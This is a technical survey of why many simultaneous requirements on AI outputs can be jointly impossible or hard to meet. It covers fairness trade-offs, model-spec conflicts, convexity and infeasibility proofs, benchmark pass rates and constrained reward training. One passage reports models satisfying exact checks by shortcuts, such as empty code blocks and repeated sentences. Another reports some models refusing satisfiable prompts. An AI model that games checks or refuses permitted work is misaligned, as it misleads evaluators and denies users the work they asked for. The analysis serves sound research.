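A well-known contradiction comes from research on fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, study scores that estimate a probability, such as a patient's probability of having a disease. They consider three conditions for two groups of people:

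- *Calibration*: within each group, a share v of the people with score v have the disease.
- *Balance for the sick*: sick people have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the healthy*: healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions seem meant to ensure that the scores work equally well for everyone. They became controversial because of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will be arrested again. Critics pointed out that it violated the two balance conditions, and its defenders replied that it was calibrated.

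Suppose each group has ten patients, and five are sick in group A but only two in group B. Let x be the average score of healthy patients and y that of sick ones. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration fixes the total score in each group: among the patients with score v, the number who are sick equals the sum of their scores, so over the whole group the scores add up to the number of sick patients. Hence

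- group A: 5x + 5y = 5
- group B: 8x + 2y = 2.

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 6x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. The only scorer that meets all three conditions therefore gives 0 to every healthy patient and 1 to every sick one, which no real test can do. The conditions can otherwise be met only if the groups have equal rates of disease. If group B also had five sick patients, the two equations would be identical, and giving everyone 0.5 would meet all three conditions.

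Any two of the conditions can be met together here, given enough information about the patients. Giving all twenty patients the same score satisfies both balance conditions. To satisfy calibration and balance for the sick, the scorer could give 0.5 to everyone in group A and to four patients in group B, two of whom are sick, and give 0 to the other six in group B. Sick patients then average 0.5 in both groups, but healthy patients average 0.5 in group A and 0.125 in group B.

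Kleinberg and colleagues prove that meeting the conditions even approximately requires either nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates across the groups. In the example, if scores stay calibrated and the groups' averages may differ by up to 0.1, sick patients in group A must still have an average score of at least 0.83.

This result holds however the scorer works, so better training can't avoid it. But the contradiction also depends on the difference in the patients' disease rates, which isn't stated in the conditions.

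### Conflicts between written principles

AI companies publish long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, about how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts in the Model Spec. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, an employee wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 requests, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 requests.

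Three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five answers failed on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other. In some of these cases, the principle "assume best intentions" clashed with the restrictions on dangerous content. If a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, helping may violate the restrictions and refusing may violate the principle.

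Five failures are only indirect evidence of a contradiction, because models from one company may share a fault, and a compliant answer might exist that none of them wrote. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary use, since the requests were meant to be difficult.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, add that a conflict can go unnoticed if all the models resolve it the same way. They examined the text of the Model Spec instead. They call two rules inconsistent if both apply in some situation and no behaviour satisfies both, even in light of the surrounding examples and exceptions. They compared only rules of equal authority, because the Model Spec ranks the others.

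The researchers divided the August 2026 version into 405 rules and sorted related ones into 32 groups. A language model searched each group five times for conflicts. For each conflict it reported, it had to describe a concrete situation and explain why nothing in the context resolved it. This produced 13 candidates, of which two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers dropped both requirements, the same groups yielded 221 candidates, of which the reviewers confirmed three.

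In one confirmed case, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into a program. One rule calls for the translation without comment, and another calls for pointing out false premises. In another, the Model Spec requires the assistant to tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons and to obey local law, which might forbid mentioning the omission. These conflicts are narrow, and stating which rule takes priority would probably settle most of them.

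There may well be more than five conflicts. The definition covers only pairs, so it excludes any three rules that conflict only when all three apply. The 405 rules form about 82,000 pairs and 11 million triples.

New rules can also introduce conflicts that nobody notices. In an experiment from *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), two language models checked a coding assistant's new rule about preserving data types against its existing rules. Neither model detected, in five attempts, that the new rule conflicted with one about invalid input. Running a saved example revealed the conflict at once, because an input that used to give 29.75 now caused an error. In a separate test with deliberately opposed rules, one model identified nine of eleven conflicts and the other identified five. Those rules were artificial, so the scores don't measure how many conflicts such a check would miss in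 practice.

### Requirements that compete for a limited resource

Requirements can be impossible to meet together even if every pair is compatible. Suppose the total of three scores can't exceed 1.5, and each score has to reach 0.6. Any two can do so, for instance with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, but all three would need a total of at least 1.8.

Checking larger groups of criteria may not reveal the problem either. Suppose a reply can have at most 200 words, and a rubric has 40 criteria that each take six words of their own to meet. Any 33 criteria can be met in 198 words, but meeting all 40 takes 240.

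When the constraints are convex sets, only groups up to a certain size have to be checked. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly discovered in 1913, applies to any finite collection of at least d + 1 convex sets in d-dimensional space. If every d + 1 of them share a point, then all of them do.

On a line, convex sets are intervals, and if every two intervals overlap, they all share a point. The interval that starts last must start before any of the others ends, so its starting point lies in all of them. This isn't true in a plane, where every two sides of a triangle meet but the three sides have no point in common. The example with three scores is in three dimensions and has four convex sets, one for the limit on the total and one for each threshold. Any three of these sets share a point, but no point lies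 in all four.

It follows that if convex constraints are jointly unsatisfiable, some group of at most d + 1 of them is also jointly unsatisfiable. This is more useful when d is small. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) considers an organisation that can mix m options, for example by sending 90% of users to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. Several parties each demand a minimum average score. Since the proportions add up to 1, the mixtures form a space of m − 1 dimensions, so any conflict can be demonstrated with at most m of the demands. If there are three models and forty demands that cannot all be met, at most three of those demands are needed to show the conflict.

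The same limit applies to choosing a single answer from m candidates, and the proof is easier. If every candidate fails at least one constraint, then for each candidate, pick a constraint it fails. These at most m constraints together rule out every candidate.

A limit of m is too large to be useful in practice because a language model can write so many replies. Describing a policy by its k average scores reduces the number of dimensions to k, but Helly's theorem still does not rule out conflicts that involve all k thresholds at once.

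### Proving that no policy works

One successful policy proves that the constraints are jointly satisfiable. Proving the opposite means ruling out every policy, and for thresholds on average scores, a single set of weights can do this. Let sᵢ(π) be policy π's average score on quality i, which has to reach τᵢ. Choose weights wᵢ that are zero or positive, with at least one positive. If

max_π Σ wᵢsᵢ(π) < Σ wᵢτᵢ,

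then no policy meets all the thresholds, because the weighted sum for such a policy would be at least Σ wᵢτᵢ. The weights are a *certificate of infeasibility*. In the example with three scores, weights of 1 are enough, since the total is at most 1.5 and the thresholds add up to 1.8. Choo and colleagues give an even smaller example. One party values only the first of two options, the other values only the second, and each demands an average of 0.6. The two averages always add up to 1, and the demands add up to 1.2.

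If no policy meets every threshold, a certificate exists, provided that the achievable average scores form a closed and bounded set. This set is convex because policies can randomise. The score combinations that would meet every threshold form a second convex set, with its corner at (τ₁, …, τ_k). Since no policy meets every threshold, the two sets share no point, so a flat surface fits between them, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the certificate's weights. None of the weights can be negative, because the second set extends upwards without limit in every score and would otherwise cross the surface.

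Weighted sums are the right tool for proving that constraints cannot all be met together, although they can miss good compromises when a system has to choose a single output. The weights also help to locate the conflict, because any constraint with a weight of zero is not needed for the proof.

The true maximum is hard to find. A training run that gets stuck at a weighted sum of 1.5 doesn't prove that no policy could reach 1.8. Proof has to come from somewhere else, such as a word limit or a complete list of the options. When there is proof, Choo and colleagues argue, it makes sense to change the options, perhaps by adding a safer mode, instead of searching longer for a compromise that doesn't exist.

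### Thresholds on averages and on every output

A policy can meet every threshold on average without ever writing an output that meets them all. Choo and colleagues illustrate this with three options and three parties:

| Option | Party 1 (needs 0.6) | Party 2 (needs 0.7) | Party 3 (needs 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
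| Mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% | 0.64 | 0.725 | 0.32 |

Every option fails at least one party, but the mixture satisfies all three on average. If the options were replies to a user, the *all-pass rate* (the share of outputs that meet every constraint) would be zero.

If every output of a policy reaches a threshold, so does the policy's average. A certificate that no policy can meet all the thresholds on average therefore also proves that no single output meets them all. But the absence of such a certificate shows only that some policy meets them on average.

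As with combination rules, whether a constraint should apply on average or to each reply depends on the requirement. A limit on unnecessary refusals concerns the average, while a warning about kidney damage has to appear in every reply that calls for it.

### When scorer error hides or invents a solution

Suppose the true quality qᵢ has to reach τᵢ, but the developer sees only a score that may be wrong by up to εᵢ in either direction. Because the true quality may be εᵢ lower than the score, the developer has to require a score of at least τᵢ + εᵢ to be certain.

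If the constraints compete, these margins add up. Suppose the true qualities can total at most B. The *slack* is what remains of B once every quality has just reached its threshold:

S = B − Σ τᵢ.

Let eᵢ be the scorer's actual error on some output. The output passes the stricter test if qᵢ + eᵢ ≥ τᵢ + εᵢ for every i. Adding up these inequalities, and using the fact that Σ qᵢ is at most B, gives

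Σ εᵢ − Σ eᵢ ≤ S.

If the scores for the output are exact, every eᵢ is zero, and the output can pass only if the slack is at least the sum of the margins. If every scorer underrates the output by the full εᵢ, the slack must be at least twice that sum. An output can pass with less slack than the sum of the margins only if the scorers overrate it.

For example, suppose completeness and brevity can total at most 1.5, and each must reach 0.70. The slack is 0.10, and an answer with 0.75 on both meets the requirements. If the scorers are accurate to within 0.04, the developer has to require a measured score of 0.74 on each to be sure the true values reach 0.70. That makes 1.48 in total, so the answer passes if it is scored exactly. If the scorers are accurate only to within 0.06, the required score rises to 0.76 on each, or 1.52 in total. The answer still meets the original requirements, but measured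 scores of 0.75 are now too low to confirm it, even if they are exact.

If k constraints have equal margins, each margin can be at most S/k, where S is the slack. A slack of 0.10 allows a margin of 0.05 for each of two scorers, 0.01 for each of ten and 0.0025 for each of forty. Adding constraints usually reduces the slack as well. If B is 4 and each constraint uses up 0.1 of it, forty constraints fit. Adding a margin of 0.05 to each reduces that number to 26.

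A developer who accepts a small risk can often use smaller margins. Suppose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance that any scorer overrates an output by more than its margin. A single constraint needs a margin of 1.64σ. With forty constraints, the union bound shows that a margin of about 3.0σ for each is enough. Each margin less than doubles, but the total rises from 1.64σ to about 121σ. This calculation assumes that outputs are drawn at random. Selecting for high scores makes large overestimates more common.

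When constraints don't compete, the margins don't add up. Each score only has to be able to reach its own raised threshold.

Without margins, scoring errors can make an impossible set of requirements look possible. Three qualities whose true values total at most 1.5 can't all reach 0.6, but an answer with 0.5 on each will appear to do so if every scorer overrates it by 0.1. The overestimates only have to add up to the shortfall, which is 0.3 here. With forty scorers and the same shortfall, 0.0075 each would be enough. If the requirements are impossible, every output that passes does so because of scoring errors, so training that rewards passing rewards only outputs that were scored wrongly.

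In compliance tests by Zhang and colleagues, three judges graded answers to the requests with the most disagreement. All five OpenAI models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time if an objection from any one judge counted as a failure. One judge objected to 48% of answers and the other two to about 36% each, mostly because they interpreted the principles differently. A set of principles may therefore look far more contradictory to one grader than to another.

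### Sudden failure in random problems

Some mathematical problems remain satisfiable as constraints are added, until a small further increase makes them unsatisfiable. The best-known example is 3-SAT, which has n variables, each true or false, and m *clauses* such as "x₃ is true, or x₇ is false, or x₈ is false". An assignment of values solves the problem if it satisfies every clause.

Each clause excludes one of the eight combinations of its three variables, and therefore an eighth of all assignments. If the clauses are random, the expected number of solutions is

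2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ,

which falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable. Solutions usually disappear earlier, because a few unusual problems with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. The cavity method, a technique from statistical physics, puts the threshold at about 4.267. In October 2026, Vorobyev, in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that large random problems with 4.268 clauses per variable almost never have a solution. From below, mathematicians have shown only that they almost always have one up to 3.52.

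As n grows, the probability of a solution approaches 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) explains the proof that such a fixed threshold exists for every clause length of three or more. Carenini proved this first, and OpenAI gave a different proof shortly afterwards.

The change is abrupt because of *frozen* variables, which have the same value in every solution. A new clause makes a solvable problem unsolvable only if all three of its variables are frozen at the values it excludes. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause does this with probability (f/2n)³, which is 1 in 64 when half the variables are frozen. A problem with 10,000 variables has over 40,000 clauses near the threshold, and at that probability, adding another hundred or so is likely to make it unsolvable.

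This applies to rubrics and model specifications in a limited way. Constraints that each exclude only an eighth of the possibilities can together exclude all of them, and meeting the first forty is little evidence that the next five can be met if most of the answer's features are already fixed.

The number 4.27 doesn't apply to rubrics, however, because the theorem assumes that clauses are drawn independently and uniformly at random, whereas people choose requirements with some idea of an acceptable answer. Two requirements are enough for a contradiction if one is for a short reply and the other for a long one. But if an expert writes a good answer first and adds only criteria that it meets, the list stays satisfiable however long it grows. Likewise in 3-SAT, if every clause agrees with one chosen assignment, that assignment is a solution however many clauses there are per variable. A reference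 answer is therefore a low-effort safeguard for a long rubric, provided someone checks it against every criterion.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Even when a solution exists, people and AI systems may need to exchange a lot of information about what they want. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) derives a lower bound on how much. In its model, N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The agents may start with different beliefs, and they exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates of each objective's expected value differ by at most ε.

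Nayebi's bound is that for some objectives and beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. In the proof, each agent knows a private number, and the value of an objective depends on the sum of these numbers. A message of t bits can distinguish at most 2ᵗ cases, so two agents need roughly log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits to agree on one objective. The M objectives involve separate numbers, so learning about one doesn't help with the next.

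The factor N² is doubtful. Nayebi adds up the bits that every pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. In the example from the proof, all the agents could send their numbers to a coordinator, which would send back the total. The number of bits sent would then grow roughly in proportion to N. The factor M is more relevant here, and it doesn't depend on adding up over pairs.

The bound is tiny for ordinary numbers of objectives. Two agents who want to agree to within 0.01, with probability 95%, need about 5.6 bits per objective. Forty objectives therefore take about 223 bits, or 28 characters of text. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every possible situation needs its own objective.

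The agents in this model are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, send messages without noise and know what information the others started with. These assumptions make the lower bound more convincing, because real agents would presumably need at least as much communication. However, the bound is a less reliable prediction for typical cases because it assumes worst-case objectives, and real objectives often overlap. For example, an assistant that learns what a user considers accurate has also learned something about what the user considers safe.

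Nayebi also proves that the agents always reach agreement eventually. The number of messages is at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. This can be impractically large, as a task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, but it is finite. The result therefore concerns the cost of agreement, and doesn't show that any set of objectives is impossible to satisfy.

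Agreement on how to score answers is separate from whether any answer can meet every constraint. Two people can agree exactly on how to measure three qualities and still find that no answer reaches 0.6 on all of them. They can also accept the same answer without agreeing on how to value every other one. Choo and colleagues use this in their method for mixing options, which suggests a mixture, asks each party only whether it is acceptable, and works out a party's exact demand only after a refusal. The method finds an acceptable mixture if one exists and otherwise proves that none does. Choo and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of options, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of parties.

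## How often models meet every constraint as the number grows

A model may never write an answer that meets every constraint, even if one exists. If only one in a thousand of its replies to a prompt passes every check, the constraints are jointly satisfiable, but a user who gets a single reply will almost never receive one that meets them all. The clearest measurements use constraints that a short program can check, such as a word count or a banned letter, because a learned judge's errors would be mixed in with the model's failures.

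### Fifteen models and up to twelve constraints

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with 36 types of constraint. Each of the 4,527 prompts combined a topic with 1 to 12 constraints. One example is a request for a short essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs checked each constraint separately.

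| Constraints at once | Average pass rate per constraint | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 8 | 41% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29% | 1.4% |

Each added constraint lowered the average pass rate by about 8% of its previous value, and the all-pass rate by about 31%. The best model, GPT-5.5, met 98% of constraints when given one at a time and 84% when given seven at a time. Its all-pass rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints, compared with six for Claude 4.7 Opus, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other twelve models. Compliance with requirements on the structure of the whole text, such as exact word or sentence counts, fell about twice as fast as compliance with requirements on particular words and letters.

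Some of these failures have little to do with meeting several constraints at once. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, while the other models kept the lower limit. The checking programs also had bugs. On one ordering puzzle, about 27% of the failures that Vasileva rechecked were correct answers in a format the program couldn't read.

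Exact checks don't rule out shortcuts either. When a prompt required blocks of code, 82% of the passing responses contained empty blocks. Another constraint required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B met it by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences but failed, because two of the three pairs that should have matched in length differed by one word.

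### Why the all-pass rate falls so fast

If a model's failures on different constraints are independent, its chance of meeting all of them is the product of its pass rates, just as accuracy multiplies for independent judges. To test for independence, Vasileva measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints. The average was 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that both always fail together. The few strong correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic (in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word) had a correlation of 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

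Raising the average pass rate of 40.7% to the eighth power gives an all-pass rate of 0.08% for eight constraints, far below the observed 5.7%. Much of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 20%, the first passes all eight about 17% of the time and the second almost never does, so the average is 8.4%. Multiplying their average pass rate of 50% by itself in the same way gives only 0.4%. Calculating the product for each of the 15 models separately and then averaging gives 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

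The remaining gap, from 1.5% to 5.7%, suggests that the failures are less independent than the average correlation implies. Eight constraints form 28 pairs, so weak correlations add up. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated verdicts, a correlation of 0.067 raises the chance of passing all eight constraints from 0.08% to about 0.5% when each has a 40.7% pass rate. The 0.067 figure is also based on medians across models, which hide any model whose failures are strongly correlated. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the programs checked the whole response, including any reasoning, which could make many constraints fail together.

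Vasileva compares how often models meet every constraint with the product of the constraints' individual pass rates, and calls the excess "synergy". It reports 26 percentage points of synergy for prompts with one constraint. This must be an artefact, because a single constraint has nothing to interact with. The baseline uses each constraint's pass rate averaged over prompts with any number of constraints, which is lower than its pass rate when it is the only constraint.

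An earlier name for the general pattern is the "curse of instructions". Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to ten compatible instructions at once. They predicted the all-pass rate by multiplying each model's success rates on the individual instructions. The predictions for ten instructions were wrong by 34 percentage points on average when those success rates came from prompts with one instruction, but by only 2 points when they came from prompts with ten. The product rule therefore works much better when it is applied to one model at a time, using success rates measured with the same number of instructions.

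Some instructions become much harder to follow when combined with others. Harada and colleagues found that, in a coding test with six style rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time alongside the other five. They also found that GPT-4o judged such tasks leniently. With five instructions, it passed 82% of responses, while exact checks passed 57%.

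Some pairs of instructions also fail far more often than their individual success rates predict. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) examined all 231 pairs from a list of instructions and found this in about 12% of the satisfiable pairs. (The confidence interval given for this figure runs only from 4.6% to 11.6%, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.) Vasileva found almost no pairs that were easier together than apart, so developers are unlikely to gain much by choosing constraints that help each other.

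### Random sets that no answer can meet

Vasileva wrote a program that rejects sets of constraints with a known conflict, to avoid testing models on impossible prompts. The program also provides an unusual estimate of how quickly randomly chosen constraints become impossible to satisfy together as their number grows.

| Constraints | Pairs | Sets rejected | Predicted from pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
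| 4 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 28 | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 98% | 99% |

The last column assumes that every pair has the same 6.2% chance of a conflict, chosen to match the first row. A set of k constraints then has no conflict with probability 0.938^(k(k−1)/2). This one rate reproduces the whole table, so pairwise conflicts are enough to explain the rise. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, a similar share of pairs is logically impossible (15 of 231, or 6.5%).

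People don't choose requirements at random, so a real rubric should contain far fewer conflicts than a random one. But forty criteria form 780 pairs, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflict per pair would make more than half of forty-item lists impossible to satisfy. Vasileva's rejection rates may also be slightly too low, because the published list of conflicts omits one pair that the paper elsewhere treats as contradictory: using every word only once, and starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one.

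Vasileva also gave the models 444 constraint sets designed to be impossible to satisfy. No response passed every check, and the models met 28% of the individual constraints. When a prompt banned a letter and also required words containing it, the models included the words 73% to 100% of the time and kept to the ban at most 7% of the time. They still favoured the words when the prompt contained up to six other constraints. When a prompt banned digits but required numbers, they usually obeyed the ban and broke the requirement.

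When models were given larger sets of constraints that could not all be met, exact character counts were among the first constraints they dropped. This is weak evidence of a preference, because models usually miss them anyway. Refusals are a poor guide to whether a task is possible. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, while the Llama models refused fewer than 1%.

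### Results from later in 2026

In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once in eight attempts, so every task had a solution. Each task spread one to three format constraints over a conversation, and the final reply had to meet all of them. Across 14 models, the average all-pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks.

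The pass rate for individual constraints stayed between 33% and 40%, so the decline came from having to meet several at once. Models met constraints from early in the conversation at least as often as recent ones, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Letting the model reason before answering helped much more than using a larger model. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, while going from 4 to 27 billion parameters added about 7 points.

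In a second set of tasks, Xu and colleagues used language models to judge softer requirements, such as keeping a persona. The tested models met 91% of the individual requirements, but with nearly seven requirements per task, they met all of them in only 53% to 77% of tasks.

Stronger models have since replaced those tested in both benchmarks, so these pass rates are out of date. A better model can handle more constraints, but it needs a high pass rate on each one. If failures are independent, a model must meet each of twelve constraints 94.4% of the time to meet all of them half the time. With forty constraints, it must meet each one 98.3% of the time.

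Better prompting can help somewhat. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) notes that repeating the instructions at the end of a prompt has often restored joint success to 90–100%. In Vasileva's tests, asking for a plan first made no consistent difference, but a round of self-correction or taking the best of five attempts let models handle one or two more constraints.

### All-or-nothing reward and partial credit

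An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if a response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. It measures what the developer wants, but rewards of 1 become rare as constraints are added. As with a gate that gives every failing answer zero, a GRPO group in which all responses fail provides no learning signal. With eight responses per prompt, about 93% of groups contain both passes and failures when 71% of responses meet every constraint. This falls to 37% of groups when 5.7% of responses meet every constraint, and to 11% when 1.4% do.

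These figures assume independent attempts at equally hard prompts, so the real shares are probably lower. In Vasileva's tests, five attempts brought only about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes.

The usual alternative is partial credit, as in rubric training. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), for example, trains on 3,000 prompts and rewards each response by the fraction of constraints it meets. Partial credit distinguishes between failed responses but, like any weighted sum, can give a high reward to a response that lacks something essential. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) add in *Replay Failures as Successes* that two responses can earn the same partial credit for meeting entirely different constraints.

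A simple model shows when each reward gives the stronger push. Suppose the policy has a separate skill for each of k constraints, and meets constraint j with probability pⱼ, independently of the others. Before GRPO's rescaling, a small increase in the log-odds of pⱼ raises the expected reward in proportion to

- pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/k under partial credit
- P(1 − pⱼ) under the all-or-nothing reward, where P is the product of all k probabilities.

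The all-or-nothing push is therefore stronger if the policy meets the other k − 1 constraints together more than one time in k. With eight equally hard constraints, the policy must meet each one more than 74% of the time. If it meets each one 41% of the time, the push from partial credit is nearly 70 times as strong as the all-or-nothing push.

Results are mixed on whether partial credit works better than an all-or-nothing reward. In *Light-IF* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved quickly and smoothly with a partial-credit reward, but its accuracy on separate test prompts stagnated with a sparse one. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained a model of the same size on prompts with two checkable constraints. The reward was either 0.5 for each constraint met or 1 only for meeting both. When the two constraints were about equally hard at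 the start, both rewards usually worked. When one was much easier, partial credit sometimes taught the model only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both.

Their theory explains how this can happen. In a simplified policy that adjusts each output separately, an output's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the policy writes a fully correct output 1% of the time, a half-correct one 30% of the time, and worthless ones otherwise. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.16, so the logit of the fully correct output grows at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008 and that of the half-correct one at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.10. The half-correct output's logit grows twelve times as fast, and that output soon displaces the better one. With the all-or-nothing reward, only the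 fully correct output's logit grows.

All-or-nothing rewards aren't better in general. Shang and colleagues also found cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, and the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. An all-or-nothing reward also requires that the model already produce some fully correct responses, which is much easier with two constraints than with twelve.

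Several methods try to combine the advantages of both:

- *ScopeIF* (2026) gives credit for near-misses, but never enough to outweigh meeting one more constraint. With eight constraints, a response that meets six earns at least 0.75 and less than 0.875, depending on how close it came on the other two.
- *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) pays more for constraints that the policy rarely meets. One that it meets 90% of the time earns 0.1, and one that it meets 10% of the time earns 0.9. Pairs that it rarely meets together earn a further bonus.
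- *Replay Failures as Successes* keeps the all-or-nothing reward but reuses failed responses. It deletes the unmet constraints from the prompt and rewards the same response as a success on the shorter list. The policy gets a signal from every replayed failure, though the replay can't show it how to meet the constraints that were deleted.

Near-miss credit can be high even when a model fails the requirement. On Vasileva's constraint that no word may appear twice, the models averaged 79% on a graded scale but passed only 28% of the time.

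*Planner-R1* (2025) trains models to make plans that satisfy many constraints. Its reward is the sum of partial credit, bonuses for completing each category of constraints and a final bonus for meeting all of them. The paper states that changing the weights on these terms leaves the best policy the same. This is true if some plan meets every constraint, because that plan earns the maximum on every term. If no such plan exists, an all-or-nothing reward is always zero, while partial credit still trains the policy to give up some constraints to meet others. The weights then help determine which ones it gives up.

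## Training to thresholds, and staying where every scorer is reliable

Instead of choosing the weights, a developer can set a level that each score must reach and let the training algorithm find suitable weights. Let s₀(π) be policy π's average on the quality to maximise, and sᵢ(π) its average on each of the other scores. The task is then to

maximise s₀(π), subject to sᵢ(π) ≥ τᵢ for every i.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*, a task with one main reward and further rewards whose averages must reach set levels.

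### How multipliers find the weights

The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ and trains the policy to maximise

s₀(π) + Σ λᵢ(sᵢ(π) − τᵢ).

After each policy update, the algorithm adjusts every multiplier with a step size η:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(τᵢ − sᵢ(π))).

A multiplier therefore rises while its score is below the threshold and falls once the score is above it, but never drops below zero.

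Suppose the medical assistant can answer a question in two ways. A thorough answer scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for caution, and a careful answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The starting policy writes careful answers 27% of the time, so its average caution is 0.61. The developer wants the most complete answers that keep average caution at 0.70 or more, with a KL penalty of strength 0.4. A careful answer loses 0.4 points of completeness and gains 0.4λ points of weighted caution. The best policy for a given λ then writes careful answers with log-odds of −1 + (0.4λ − 0.4)/0.4, or λ − 2. If η is 15 and the policy reaches its best response in every round, the first five rounds are:

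| Round | Multiplier | Average caution | Average completeness | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.548 | 0.852 | +2.28 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 0.728 | 0.672 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.686 | 0.714 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.707 | 0.693 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 0.697 | 0.703 | +0.05 |

The multiplier settles at 2, where the policy writes both kinds of answer equally often. The multiplier is the rate at which the objective falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold by 0.01 would lower the objective by about 0.02 points, half from lost completeness and half from extra KL penalty.

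The policy still trains on a weighted sum, but the developer no longer has to guess the weight. The method also corrects for some distortions caused by rescaling scores. For example, if the training algorithm doubled the effective weight of caution, the multiplier would settle at half its usual value.

In this example, however, any step size above 20 would make the multiplier swing without settling. Without a KL penalty, the policy would produce only thorough answers whenever the multiplier was below 1 and only careful ones whenever it was above 1. The average over many rounds could be right even though no single policy was, but a developer has to release a single policy. One remedy is *optimistic* updates, which use the last step to predict the next one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies them to language models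 with several constrained rewards, so that both the final policy and the average converge.

### Multipliers that never stop growing

Now suppose the developer drops the main objective and demands at least 0.75 for both completeness and caution. Every mixture of the two answers has average scores that total 1.4, but the thresholds total 1.5, so with a step size of 5 the two multipliers together grow by at least 0.5 in every round. The policy soon settles on an even mixture, but the multipliers keep growing, and after 400 rounds each is about 100. A grading error that raises an answer's caution score by 0.01 then adds about one point to its reward and multiplies its odds by about 12, despite the KL penalty.

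The same thing happens whenever no policy can meet all the thresholds on average. If the weights wᵢ are an infeasibility certificate, Σ wᵢλᵢ grows in every round by at least

η(Σ wᵢτᵢ − max Σ wᵢsᵢ),

which is a fixed positive number. At least one multiplier must therefore grow without limit. A rising multiplier doesn't prove that the constraints are impossible, though, because the policy may just be learning slowly.

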